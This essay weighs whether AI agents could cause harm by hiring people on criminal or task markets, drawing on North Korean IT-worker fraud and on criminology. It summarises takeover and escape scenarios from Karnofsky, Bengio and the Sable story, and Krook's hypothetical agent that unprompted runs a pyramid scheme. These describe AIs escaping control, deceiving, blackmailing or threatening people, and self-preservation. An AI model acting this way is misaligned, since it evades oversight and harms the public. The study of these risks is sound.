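# Could AI pursue a harmful goal by hiring people on criminal markets? The arguments and the evidence from North Korean online fraud

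## Criminal markets, AI agents and the North Korean groups

A criminal market, or black market, is trade in illegal goods or services, where no court will enforce a deal. Drugs are the best-known example, but people also buy stolen data, malicious software and other criminals' labour. Much of this trade now takes place online between strangers. Some AI systems can now send messages, place orders and make payments with little supervision. Could such a system cause serious harm by paying people to do what it cannot do itself? Could a person who wants to cause that harm use an AI system to manage the hiring?

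There are roughly three views. The first is that an AI system could act in the world by paying people. The second is that criminal help is too unreliable to buy from a distance. The third is that the main danger comes from criminals and states using AI for their own purposes. Much of the evidence comes from North Korea, whose government earns money by placing its programmers in foreign companies under false names and by stealing cryptocurrency. People abroad help with both, and some of them do not know whom they are helping.

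### Trade without courts

Criminal markets survive because traders have found substitutes for the law, without which trade would probably collapse. A buyer who pays a stranger for something illegal and receives nothing cannot sue, is unlikely to go to the police, and probably does not know the seller's real name. The seller knows this in advance. Buyers can cheat too, for instance by denying that the goods arrived.

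One substitute is reputation. A seller has reason to stay honest as long as the future sales that a good name brings are worth more than the gain from cheating today. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) measured the value of reputation on two online drug markets that together held more than 90% of the trade in 2014 and 2015. Both had customer ratings much like those of an ordinary shopping site. In March 2015 one of the two vanished, and its sellers had to open new accounts on the other with no rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert could still recognise them by their encryption keys, so they could compare the same sellers' prices before and after they lost their ratings. Prices fell by up to 9% on average and took about three months to recover, which is also how long a newcomer needs to earn a high rating. Sellers lost about $4,800 in revenue on average.

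Reputation protects small, repeated purchases much better than large, unusual ones. A seller with $4,800 at stake has good reason to deliver a $200 order but little reason to deliver on a single $50,000 job, since the seller could keep the payment and start again under a new name. The $4,800 figure comes from drug sellers a decade ago, so it is only a rough guide for other trades.

For larger sums, traders use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller has done the work. On the drug markets, the platform held the buyer's money while the seller posted the goods. It released the payment once the buyer confirmed their arrival, or after a few weeks if the buyer didn't respond. Some criminal communities run their own escrow service, according to *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), because it gives them control over disputes and possibly a commission.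 But everyone then has to trust whoever holds the money. The market that vanished in 2015 had a reputation for stability and professionalism, yet its administrators closed it to steal their users' deposits, including escrow payments, and left with about $34 million.

Criminals also sell one another specialised services, whose quality is harder to check than that of a parcel of drugs. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examines 491 threads from 2020 to 2025 on a large Russian-language crime forum, all about one such service, which disguises malicious software so that antivirus programs miss it. Parts of this trade resemble the legitimate software business, with subscriptions, customer support and refunds. Some buyers recruit a developer on a monthly salary, and a few offer to put the first month's pay in escrow. An organiser (whoever sets the goal of a scheme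 and directs the others, whether a person, a state or an AI system) can therefore buy skills that it lacks. Because buyers and sellers can't take disputes to court, the forum has guarantors who hold money and settle disputes, and its moderators require deposits from some sellers. A small core of well-connected members seems to act as trusted intermediaries for the rest.

Even so, experienced members of the forum reckon that most sellers of this service either cheat or deliver poor work. This is only an impression, and disappointed customers surely complain more than satisfied ones. Still, Jeannot and colleagues found many sellers who refused to let buyers test the product, invented reviews or disappeared after payment. One-time buyers fared worst because they had no long-standing relationship with a seller. Police and researchers also read these forums, so any newcomer might be an investigator.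 Newcomers who want a single large, unusual job are therefore among the worst-placed customers.

### Tool, manager or organiser

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, such as sending messages or making payments. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) contrasts a chatbot, which can tell you which train from Paris to London is best, with an agent, which will book you the ticket. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) adopts an older definition, in which an agent works autonomously, deals with others, reacts to its surroundings and takes the initiative.

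Campedelli sorts crimes involving AI using a scheme from Hayward and Maas, which separates crimes *with* AI, crimes *against* AI and crimes *by* AI. The last group includes a case from about 2015 in which an agent bought illegal goods online. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that only this group raises hard problems about who acted and who is to blame. The scheme is a little too coarse for the question of hired helpers, because "crimes by AI" can cover both an agent that breaks the law because a criminal told it to and one that does so without being asked. It is better to distinguish three roles.

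In the first role, AI is a tool. A fraudster plans the fraud, finds and pays the helpers, and uses a chatbot to write the emails.

In the second, AI is a manager. A person orders the crime, but the agent plans the steps and finds, instructs and pays the people who carry them out. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent for help with a bank robbery, and the agent splits the physical work among several hired people. Some of them might be unwitting participants, who do part of a crime without knowing that it is one.

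In the third role, AI is the organiser and no human wants the harm. Krook gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people to register the company and run the meetings, and has the scheme working within weeks, which horrifies the user. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and users did not intend.

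*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same main distinction. It defines malicious use as "using something, such as an AI system, to intentionally cause harm", which covers the tool and the manager, and it treats loss of control over an AI system separately, under malfunctions. People who argue about AI and crime often wrongly apply evidence about one role to another. If a gang writes its fraudulent messages with a chatbot, that is no reason to think an AI system would organise a fraud unprompted. An agent that behaves well when left alone might still follow a criminal's orders. Some cases are mixed. Krook considers an agent that receives a criminal order and then commits a different and larger crime than the user intended, which makes it a manager at first and an organiser afterwards.

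### Who the North Korean groups are

In the IT worker scheme, North Korea places its own staff in remote jobs abroad under false or borrowed identities. The workers do real programming for their employers, and most of their pay goes to the state. In the other activity, cryptocurrency theft, North Korean groups break into exchanges and similar companies and take the digital money they hold.

The most detailed public account of both is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The MSMT is a group of eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, that tracks breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea (officially the DPRK). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), an outside review, describes it as one of the most comprehensive overviews of the North Korean cyber system.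 However, the only source for many of its claims is information from a member government, which outsiders cannot check, and these governments are North Korea's opponents. Security companies also supplied part of the data, so the broad picture does not depend on the governments alone.

The thieves belong mostly to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. One of its institutes houses at least four hacking groups, which outsiders often lump together as the Lazarus Group. Two of them, known as TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, grew out of a special team that the bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. TraderTraitor carried out the largest reported cryptocurrency theft, of nearly $1.5 billion, in February 2025. SecurityWeek, reporting on American sanctions, describes a university in Pyongyang that trains the hackers, many of whom then take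 posts in the bureau's units.

Several North Korean bodies run teams of IT workers. The ministries for defence and atomic energy have teams, as do the ruling party's munitions department, which controls the most IT worker companies, and Office 39, which raises money for the leadership. According to the MSMT, each team has a manager who makes sure the workers have identity papers and payment accounts and meet a monthly quota. The IT workers also overlap with the thieves. Some carry out hacking operations, and the two groups increasingly share methods and goals. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* names eight people and two organisations that handled money from both groups.

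Sanctions explain much of why a state would run such schemes. In 2017, in response to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, the UN Security Council barred other states from giving North Koreans work permits and required them to send home, by the end of 2019, those already earning money on their territory. Asset freezes shut the main state bodies out of ordinary banking. A North Korean programmer can thus hardly take a foreign job under his own name, but he can still work remotely under someone else's. North Korea turned to cryptocurrency theft around 2017, when its economy was deteriorating and the young cryptocurrency industry had plenty of money and weak security. The schemes have continued because they are profitable, and not only out of necessity. The MSMT believes that North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than before the sanctions tightened, thanks to these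 thefts and to arms sales to Russia. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* estimates that the IT worker scheme alone brought in nearly $800 million that year.

### Why compare them with AI, and where the comparison fails

An IT worker in Pyongyang who wants a job in Texas is in a position rather like an AI agent's. He cannot turn up in person, and he has no legal identity that an employer or a bank would accept. For anything that requires a physical presence, an address or a valid name, he needs a facilitator, a person paid to do a part of a fraud that the organiser cannot do from a distance. Many facilitators keep a laptop farm, a home or office full of employers' computers, so that the worker seems to be in the right country. The FBI's October alert, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*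 (2026), describes Americans who help, knowingly or unknowingly, and a growing range of tasks that the workers pay them to do. Some workers now hand over the job itself to freelancers in South Asia or West Africa and keep the difference in pay.

Some of these facilitators come from outside criminal markets. The FBI describes advertisements on ordinary job boards, aimed at people who are short of money. An AI agent could likewise recruit people through a human-task marketplace, a website where people or AI agents post paid tasks for people to do.

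The workers most comparable to an AI agent are those who work from North Korea itself. They depend more heavily on foreign facilitators than workers stationed in China or Russia, who have easier access to banks and helpers. The MSMT judges that this dependence leaves their schemes more open to disruption.

A state backs every one of these groups. The MSMT estimated that early in 2025 North Korea had between 1,000 and 2,000 IT workers abroad and another 450 to 1,200 at home, and an older UN estimate put the number abroad as high as 10,000. The state also has front companies, trusted citizens living in other countries, and security officers who watch some of the teams to prevent defections. According to the FBI, no other country puts state resources and talent from the whole nation into this kind of job fraud. If even other governments have not done the same, North Korea's success is only limited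 evidence of what a lone criminal with an AI agent, or an agent acting on its own, could do. How much the difference matters depends on what the staff do. They spend much of their day writing code, applications and messages, which AI systems can do, but the trusted citizens abroad are harder to replace.

The North Korean case is also limited as evidence because people in Pyongyang want the money and give the orders. It can show what an organiser can achieve through hired strangers, but not whether an AI system would ever set out to do so on its own.

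### Five conditions

For an organiser to get serious harm done through paid helpers, five things must all hold.

1. There must be a workable plan, one that would cause the harm if people carried it out.
2. The organiser must have money, in a form that helpers will accept.
3. People must be willing to act, whether they know what they are part of or not.
4. They must perform competently, which includes actually doing the job instead of keeping the payment.
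5. The scheme must escape detection for long enough to finish.

The scheme needs all five conditions, so its chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. If each probability is 80%, the scheme succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and if any one is only 5%, the scheme's chance is at most 5%. A sceptic therefore only needs to show that one condition is unlikely to hold, and people who doubt that anyone can buy reliable criminal help usually point to the fourth.

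Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the chance of success. An organiser that could make twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance, would succeed at least once with a probability of about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and an AI agent might make attempts very cheaply. But the attempts would not be independent. Each failure leaves behind payments, messages and disgruntled helpers, any of which may lead the police to the next attempt, so the fifth condition gets harder to meet with each failure.

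## The case that AI could act in the world through people it pays

An AI system runs on computers that people can switch off. It has no body, so it cannot carry a box or open a locked door. Many people infer that, until someone builds much better robots, AI can do harm only through computers, such as by hacking or fraud. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the fear that AI systems could take over the world.

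He answers that AI systems could take control of robots, but may not need to, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. A company in London can have a warehouse built in Poland without its directors doing any of the building. The directors need money and people who will do as they ask, and several writers argue that an AI system could get both.

### Karnofsky's argument

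Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the fullest version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether those systems could succeed. He assumes that they are about as clever as people, and that each can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He thinks the danger doesn't depend on a superintelligence with abilities far beyond ours, which earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined.

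The argument starts with how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a large system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky, drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, supposes that the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ calculations to train and that each copy needs about 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies of it for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

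Many of these copies would have the skills of highly paid people, such as software engineers and financial traders. They could earn a lot of money, rent more computers with it and run still more copies.

Anyone who could unplug the AI systems' servers could still stop them, so the systems would need computers and buildings beyond their opponents' control. Karnofsky suggests that they could win some human allies by giving them valuable inventions or instructions for getting rich. They could deceive, blackmail or threaten others, or promise to treat them well once AI was in charge. The allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to spot. The AI systems could use this base to earn more money, recruit more people and build weapons, until governments hesitated to attack.

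Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous even without a body. He compares it to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would surely worry about them, although they could not touch anything on Earth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks software is harmless simply because it is software. But much of the comparison's force comes from the size of the population. If there were only one such person, most of us would expect some fraud or hacking, and few would fear for civilisation.

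The argument therefore assumes many capable AI systems that cooperate with one another. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people cautiously run only a few AI systems. Plenty of computing power would be available to rent there, so a single AI could break into some servers, copy itself a few times and recruit a handful of people. These people would rent more computers for what looked like an ordinary trading business. This version starts with fewer AI systems, but the plan is still for them to become many. Karnofsky calls his account of how this might happen "necessarily speculative".

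He is also writing about the defeat of all humanity, a much larger outcome than most crimes. Serious but limited harm would take fewer copies and less money. But his reasons for thinking that the AI systems would be rich and could keep recruiting depend largely on there being many of them, so they don't apply to one AI agent with a small budget.

### Bengio on rogue AI

*How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, describes several ways an AI system could come to pursue a harmful goal. Most simply, a hateful or unstable person could give it one. An AI could also adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal, for example by treating people as obstacles to a task they had set. Competition might increase the risk, since companies and armed forces have reason to prefer more powerful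 and autonomous systems, and some of these might come to put their own survival first.

A month later Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which invites readers to put numbers on the danger with this formula:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

A is the event that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build an AI that outperforms people at a vast range of tasks. B is that someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal, and C is that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences protect us anyway. The middle part of the formula is the chance of B or C. If B and C were independent and each had a probability of 30%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7² = 51%. A reader who is sure that AI would never turn harmful by itself can set P(C) to zero but still has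 to account for P(B). The formula has no separate term for whether people would do what an AI paid them to do.

Bengio thinks an AI that has to work through people can still be catastrophically dangerous if it can "manipulate or pay humans for tasks". He compares rogue AI with corporations, whose employees often don't see the consequences of what the company does as a whole. Some companies pollute and pay the fine because that costs less than stopping, and he regards criminal organisations as the extreme case. The comparison makes it plausible that people who each know little can do great harm together. But an organiser on a criminal market, unlike a corporation, can't rely on courts to enforce contracts.

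Bengio also claims that "organized crime is likely to execute well-paid tasks without even knowing" that an AI is paying. It is easy to accept that criminals wouldn't know, because buyers and sellers on criminal markets usually hide their identities. The claim that criminals are likely to carry out the tasks is more doubtful. Bengio gives no evidence for it, and on the Russian-language crime forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied, many sellers took the money and disappeared.

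### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a fictional takeover by an AI named Sable, which its publisher, Penguin, describes as "one possible extinction scenario". The blogger Scott Alexander retells the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). Copies of Sable escape from the company that made it, steal cryptocurrency and spend it on renting computers for a large copy that nobody is monitoring. Sable gathers human helpers, including people who believe it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. It gets factories and laboratories built, starts a pandemic, and gains more computing power as people turn to AI for cures, until it can run everything without people.

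Sable therefore needs its helpers only for a while. People disagree about how long a real AI would need them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that AI systems could soon sustain themselves without humans, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never be able to.

On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* supports the story by arguing that an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking users", much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares also give real examples. AI systems planned a storytelling event and invited people. An AI's mistake led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI withdrew one of its chatbots, the number of users who demanded it back surprised some of the company's researchers.

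These cases show that people will go somewhere or speak up because of an AI, sometimes without being paid. But the people involved gave up very little, and nobody had to break the law. The crime bosses are a closer match, but a boss in prison usually has a reputation that people fear and old associates outside who can punish anyone who cheats. An AI that has just escaped from its developer would have neither, at least at first.

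*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another page on the book's website, argues that closing off one route wouldn't help much. If governments secured the internet and the laboratories, a superintelligence would find another route, perhaps founding its own religion. This may well be true of a superintelligence, but it gives little reason to think a weaker system could do the same.

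Reviewers have mostly criticised how Sable becomes so powerful. Alexander objects to an invented technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips, which he considers an unjustified extra assumption. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), complains that the story depends on a sudden jump to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't need such a jump, and Collier disagrees. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones, partly to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

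Alexander also finds the hacking and the AI boyfriends needlessly dramatic, because he expects investors to compete to build automated factories for AI to run. If he is right, an AI that people trust would have little need to recruit anyone in secret. Paid helpers would matter most to an AI that had escaped or that nobody trusted, and to a person using AI for a crime.

### Errands and divided tasks

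Krook starts from much weaker AI. He says an AI agent can drive a car, move objects and meet people by hiring someone to do it, whereas earlier researchers assumed that agents couldn't do physical tasks or would have to wait for advanced robots. An agent can even make use of a person's sense of smell, for example by asking a courier whether food has gone off. It needs only a payment card or an account that its user has given it, and a website where people offer their labour.

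His best illustration is a job that an AI agent posted in February 2026 on RentAHuman, a marketplace for hiring people to do tasks. The job was to meet the agent's user, David, at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30 that evening and hand him a cold Pepsi. The agent estimated that it would take at most half an hour, including buying the drink.

Krook's second point is that an agent can divide a large job among several people. To arrange a surprise party, for example, it could pay one person to book a room, another to collect a cake and a third to bring balloons, and none of them would need to know whose birthday it is. If the overall purpose were criminal, each helper might still see only a harmless errand. Krook argues that these unwitting helpers would generally not be guilty of the crime.

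Dividing the work would make it easier for a criminal organiser to find willing people. Someone who would refuse to join a crime may willingly run an errand, so the organiser might not need a criminal market. It would also mean that no single helper could tell the police much. But people who don't know the purpose of a job can't correct its mistakes. Dividing the work also fails when part of the crime is plainly illegal on its own, because whoever does that part will know they are committing a crime.

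Krook compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. He notes that in these films the original plan almost always fails and the mastermind has to make a new one. An AI agent whose helpers knew nothing of the plan would have to do all the improvising itself, from a distance, relying on whatever the helpers chose to report.

### Possible now, and possible later

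These writers have very different AI systems in mind. Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AIs that can do any remote job as well as a person. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and in January 2026 he thought such a system could be one or two years away. In 2023 Bengio said that AI was not yet competent enough to wreak havoc. The media project AI in Context, which turned the Sable story into a film, wrote in its list of changes that the book gives Sable several abilities that the most powerful models of the time lacked. It thought more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without those abilities.

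Krook is the only one of these writers who says the danger has already arrived. He writes that "relatively simple AI agents are now capable of physical crimes", but also that agents "could soon" be able to plan, coordinate and carry out a crime. The errand in Barcelona supports the narrower claim that an agent can now write a clear request for a physical task and offer it to strangers. A serious crime would usually require the agent to direct several people, notice when one of them had failed or lied, and change the plan without alarming the others. Krook's bank robbery and pyramid scheme are imagined, so they can't show that an agent can do this.

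### Which conditions the arguments cover

The table shows which of the five conditions for a successful scheme each writer argues for and which each takes for granted.

| | Workable plan | Money | Willing people | Competent work | Escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Assumes | Argues: skilled work and trading | Argues: rewards, deception, threats | Assumes | Argues: property in people's names |
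| Bengio | Assumes | Assumes | Argues: some people are easily led | Assumes | Leaves open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Assumes | Illustrates: theft in the story | Argues: cases of people responding to AI | Assumes | Argues: too many routes to close |
| Krook | Argues in part: AI has helped to plan crimes | Assumes: the user's card | Argues: each part looks harmless | Assumes | Argues in part: many hands are hard to trace |

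All four give reasons to think that some people would help, but little reason to think that the helpers would do the job properly, which sceptics doubt. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers, or Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence, could presumably choose helpers carefully and withstand many failures. The gap may therefore not matter much to their arguments, but it matters a lot for a single agent with a few thousand dollars.

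A defender of the view could reply that an organiser doesn't need reliable helpers if it can afford spare ones. If each helper has a 50% chance of doing the job, hiring three independent helpers raises the chance that at least one does it to about 88% (1 − 0.5³). But each extra helper could also inform on the organiser. If each has a 10% chance of going to the police, the chance that somebody does rises from 10% with one helper to about 27% with three (1 − 0.9³).

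## The case that criminal help is too unreliable to buy at a distance

Anyone who pays for a crime relies on people who have good reasons to cheat and may gain by going to the police. Most criminals deal with this problem by keeping their businesses small and working with people they know. An AI agent knows nobody and can't meet the people it hires, so sceptics expect it to do worse than an ordinary criminal.

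### Why criminal businesses stay small

In the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), the economist Peter Reuter explained why illegal businesses tend to be small. He and Jonathan Rubinstein had studied illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s. They found many small, often short-lived businesses competing with one another, whereas official accounts held that a single group controlled such trades in many cities through violence and bribery. Some bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because they couldn't find and coerce all their rivals.

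Reuter argues that the same forces operate well beyond New York, and much of his argument concerns employees. They know what the boss has done and sometimes what he is about to do, and the police usually go easy on a minor figure who informs on a more important one. This gives the boss a reason to employ few people.

A boss can protect himself in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. He can divide the business so that few people know him. A heroin wholesaler, for example, may have agents recruit the people who dilute the drug, and those people may never learn his name. He can pay extra for loyalty. He can frighten his staff, but then he has to pay thugs, and pay the staff more because he might punish an innocent employee for someone else's betrayal. He can also hire relatives. An AI agent could divide the work, and could pay well if it had the money. It would find it harder to frighten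 people it couldn't reach, and it has no relatives to hire.

Criminals are also poor workers. An undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery business credited his ability to turn up on time at the right place, which made him stand out among criminals. Supervision is difficult too, because people doing illegal work often insist on doing it out of sight. This gives bosses a reason to buy services from independent suppliers instead of employing anyone, but suppliers bring their own risks. For example, drug enforcement agencies set up fake airlift companies because marijuana importers used to hire independent ones.

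Paying by results only works if the buyer can check the results. An organiser can test software from anywhere, but to check physical work it must rely on the helper's word, a photograph or a second helper, any of which may mislead it. Evidence that proves the helper did the job may also help to convict whoever ordered it.

Reuter thinks criminals' difficulty in borrowing may matter even more than their difficulty with staff. A bank that lends to an airline can read its audited accounts and take the aircraft if the airline stops paying. A criminal can't offer audited accounts or enforceable security, and his business may collapse when he goes to prison, so he has to fund its growth from his own profits. This hardly limited heroin importers, who could double their money with one successful deal, but it seriously limited illegal lotteries, which needed large cash reserves. An AI agent that wanted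 to hire many people would likewise need to have the money already, or earn or steal it first.

Small criminal businesses can still do a lot of harm. The heroin trade worked through separate importers, wholesalers and retailers, who together supplied a great many people. But each of them bought and sold the same thing repeatedly, and nobody had to coordinate the whole chain. An unusual plan, in which several strangers must do different things in the right order, can't rely on the market to coordinate it.

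### Trust between criminals

Besides having no courts, criminals who want to work together can't advertise freely or get an official body to certify their work, as the sociologist Diego Gambetta explains in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009). *Criminals bond over violent acts*, an article from Canada's national police force, describes thieves who rob each other and partners who testify for the prosecution. It cites the memoirs of the FBI's Joseph Pistone, who found little trust even among mafia members who had sworn an oath.

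Criminals still cooperate. Greene (2024) argues in *Trusting the Untrustworthy* that the profits are high enough for them to find ways around the obstacles. In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (2019), Gambetta and Przepiorka describe one way, in which partners give each other evidence of their own crimes. Either can then expose the other to legal punishment, so both have a reason to keep their word without having to threaten punishment of their own.

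Exchanging incriminating evidence works only if both sides have something to lose. An AI agent can't go to prison, so its confession wouldn't reassure a helper. The helper could hold evidence against the person behind the agent, but that person may be using an agent to stay hidden. The organiser would then have evidence against the helper and give nothing in return. A careful criminal would see the risk of blackmail and stay away, leaving the organiser with people who are reckless, desperate or planning to take the money and disappear. Reuter describes a similar problem with loans to criminals. Lenders can't tell a cautious dealer from a reckless one, so they charge both a high rate, and the cautious one doesn't borrow.

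Helpers who work out what a job is for can also blackmail the buyer, and paying them once doesn't guarantee that the demands will stop.

### The dull part of crime

Much criminal work is tedious, and helpers get bored. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Ben Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews and messages from forums and chat channels to study the people who keep online criminal services running. Criminals used to build or buy their own tools for attacking websites, but now they can rent an attack as a service. Somebody has to maintain that service and deal with its customers, and the work brings little status and teaches few advanced skills. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that people are far more likely to leave this work through burnout than through the justice system.

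One might expect criminals to give their dull work to AI agents, which don't get bored. To see whether they had, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for their paper *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They found nearly 98,000 discussions related to AI between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

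Forum members almost never discussed using AI agents for the logistics of crime, such as setting up servers or collecting the proceeds, and nobody seemed to be selling such a service. They used AI to mass-produce text and images for spam websites, fake accounts and romance scams, but still did a lot of the work by hand. In 2026 many more members took up AI coding assistants, and some began to use agents for routine administration. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful out of the tools.

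Hughes and colleagues argue that if agents were transforming cybercrime, guides and paid services would have appeared on the forums, as they did for earlier tools. This is a reasonable inference about ordinary cybercriminals, but anyone can join these forums, so they provide little evidence about closed groups or states. People with a profitable method may also keep it to themselves. The study covers online crime, not the hiring of strangers for physical jobs. And if dull work does hold many criminal businesses back, AI could help them considerably once it does that work well.

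### If it is so easy, why is it rare?

When Krook put a summary of his argument online, some readers doubted that what he described would work in practice. One pointed out that people could already split a crime into small jobs and hire a different person for each, and that some do, but it hasn't become a huge problem. The reader also thought that for most crimes at least some of the helpers would have to know what was going on, and challenged Krook to name specific crimes and plans that would work.

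One of Krook's own examples supports the second point. In it, an AI agent asks someone to hire a van that a terrorist later uses in an attack. The terrorist is guilty even if the person who hired the van is entirely innocent.

Another reader doubted that an AI would recruit unwitting helpers by accident. To keep helpers ignorant of a plan, the reader argued, an agent must work out what to hide from them, so it must have some idea that the plan is wrong. Older coding agents often broke things because they understood their surroundings badly, which is quite different from careful concealment. This is a good objection to the scenario in which a user innocently asks for "lots of money" and the agent secretly recruits people for a fraud. It doesn't apply when a person orders the crime, because that person supplies the intention.

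Piecemeal hiring hasn't become a large problem, but how much that tells us about AI depends on the reason. If few crimes divide neatly, or if hired strangers are too unreliable, AI won't change much. But perhaps criminals find it exhausting to write instructions for a dozen strangers and chase them all for a result. An AI agent could do that easily, in which case the past would be a poor guide. Both explanations probably play a part, and we can't tell from the record how much each contributes.

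### Persuasion and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more general reason for doubt. They think people worry too much about how intelligent AI will become and too little about its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A very capable system still has to get power, and society can make that difficult, for instance through financial controls.

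They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think existing tests don't settle this because participants risked so little. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. A person who will donate £20 after talking to a chatbot might still refuse to do anything dangerous for it.

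The prediction is contested. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion have already been proved wrong or soon will be. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes other parts of the essay's argument, including the idea that society can control AI well enough without making its goals safe.

Hiring people may not require superhuman persuasion, though, because payment changes what is in a person's interest. According to Reuter, a clerk in an illegal New York lottery earned about $200 a week in the mid-1970s, when a bank teller earned about $175. The penalties were modest, and so was the extra pay. For a job that could bring decades in prison, an organiser would probably have to pay far more, or find people who misjudge the risk or don't know about it.

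In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers needn't wait for AI to spread slowly through companies, as legitimate users often must. They still expect physical obstacles to matter. A biological attack, for example, requires materials, specialised equipment and skills that people can't fully put into words. An errand-runner who doesn't know the plan won't have those skills, and someone who has them will probably realise what the work is for.

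### What unreliability does to the odds

An invented example shows how much reliability matters. Suppose a scheme has five steps, each done by a different helper, and each step works 80% of the time. All five steps then work about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 86% (1 − 0.672⁵). But if each attempt also carries a 20% risk of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

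The organiser needs to succeed before it is exposed. Suppose that exposure ruins the current attempt and prevents any others. If *p* is the chance that all five steps work, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8*p*, and the organiser gets to try again with probability 0.8(1 − *p*). Even with no limit on attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.8*p* ÷ (1 − 0.8(1 − *p*)). The table compares this with the chance for an organiser that can make 20 attempts whether or not it is exposed.

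| Chance that each step works | All five steps work | Ever succeeds, if exposure ends the scheme | Succeeds within 20 attempts, if exposure changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 33% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 3% | 11% | 47% |

For strangers hired to commit a crime, 80% reliability per step may be too high an estimate, because experienced members of the Russian-language crime forum rated most sellers poorly. At 50% per step, the sceptic has a strong case if exposure does end the scheme.

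People who take the danger more seriously can reply that an AI would lose less than a person if a scheme failed or was exposed. Prison wouldn't deter it, it can run many attempts at once, and it may lose only an account when a person would lose years of freedom. It could also save money on managers. Reuter notes that skilled managers are expensive for a criminal business because they could earn good money legally and would risk losing that income. An AI that did the managing itself would leave one fewer human to inform on the scheme, though its records might be just as useful to the police.

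The reply holds only if the AI can keep running after someone discovers what it is doing. An agent that depends on a company's servers and a user's payment card can lose both within hours. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could monitor users through chatbots.

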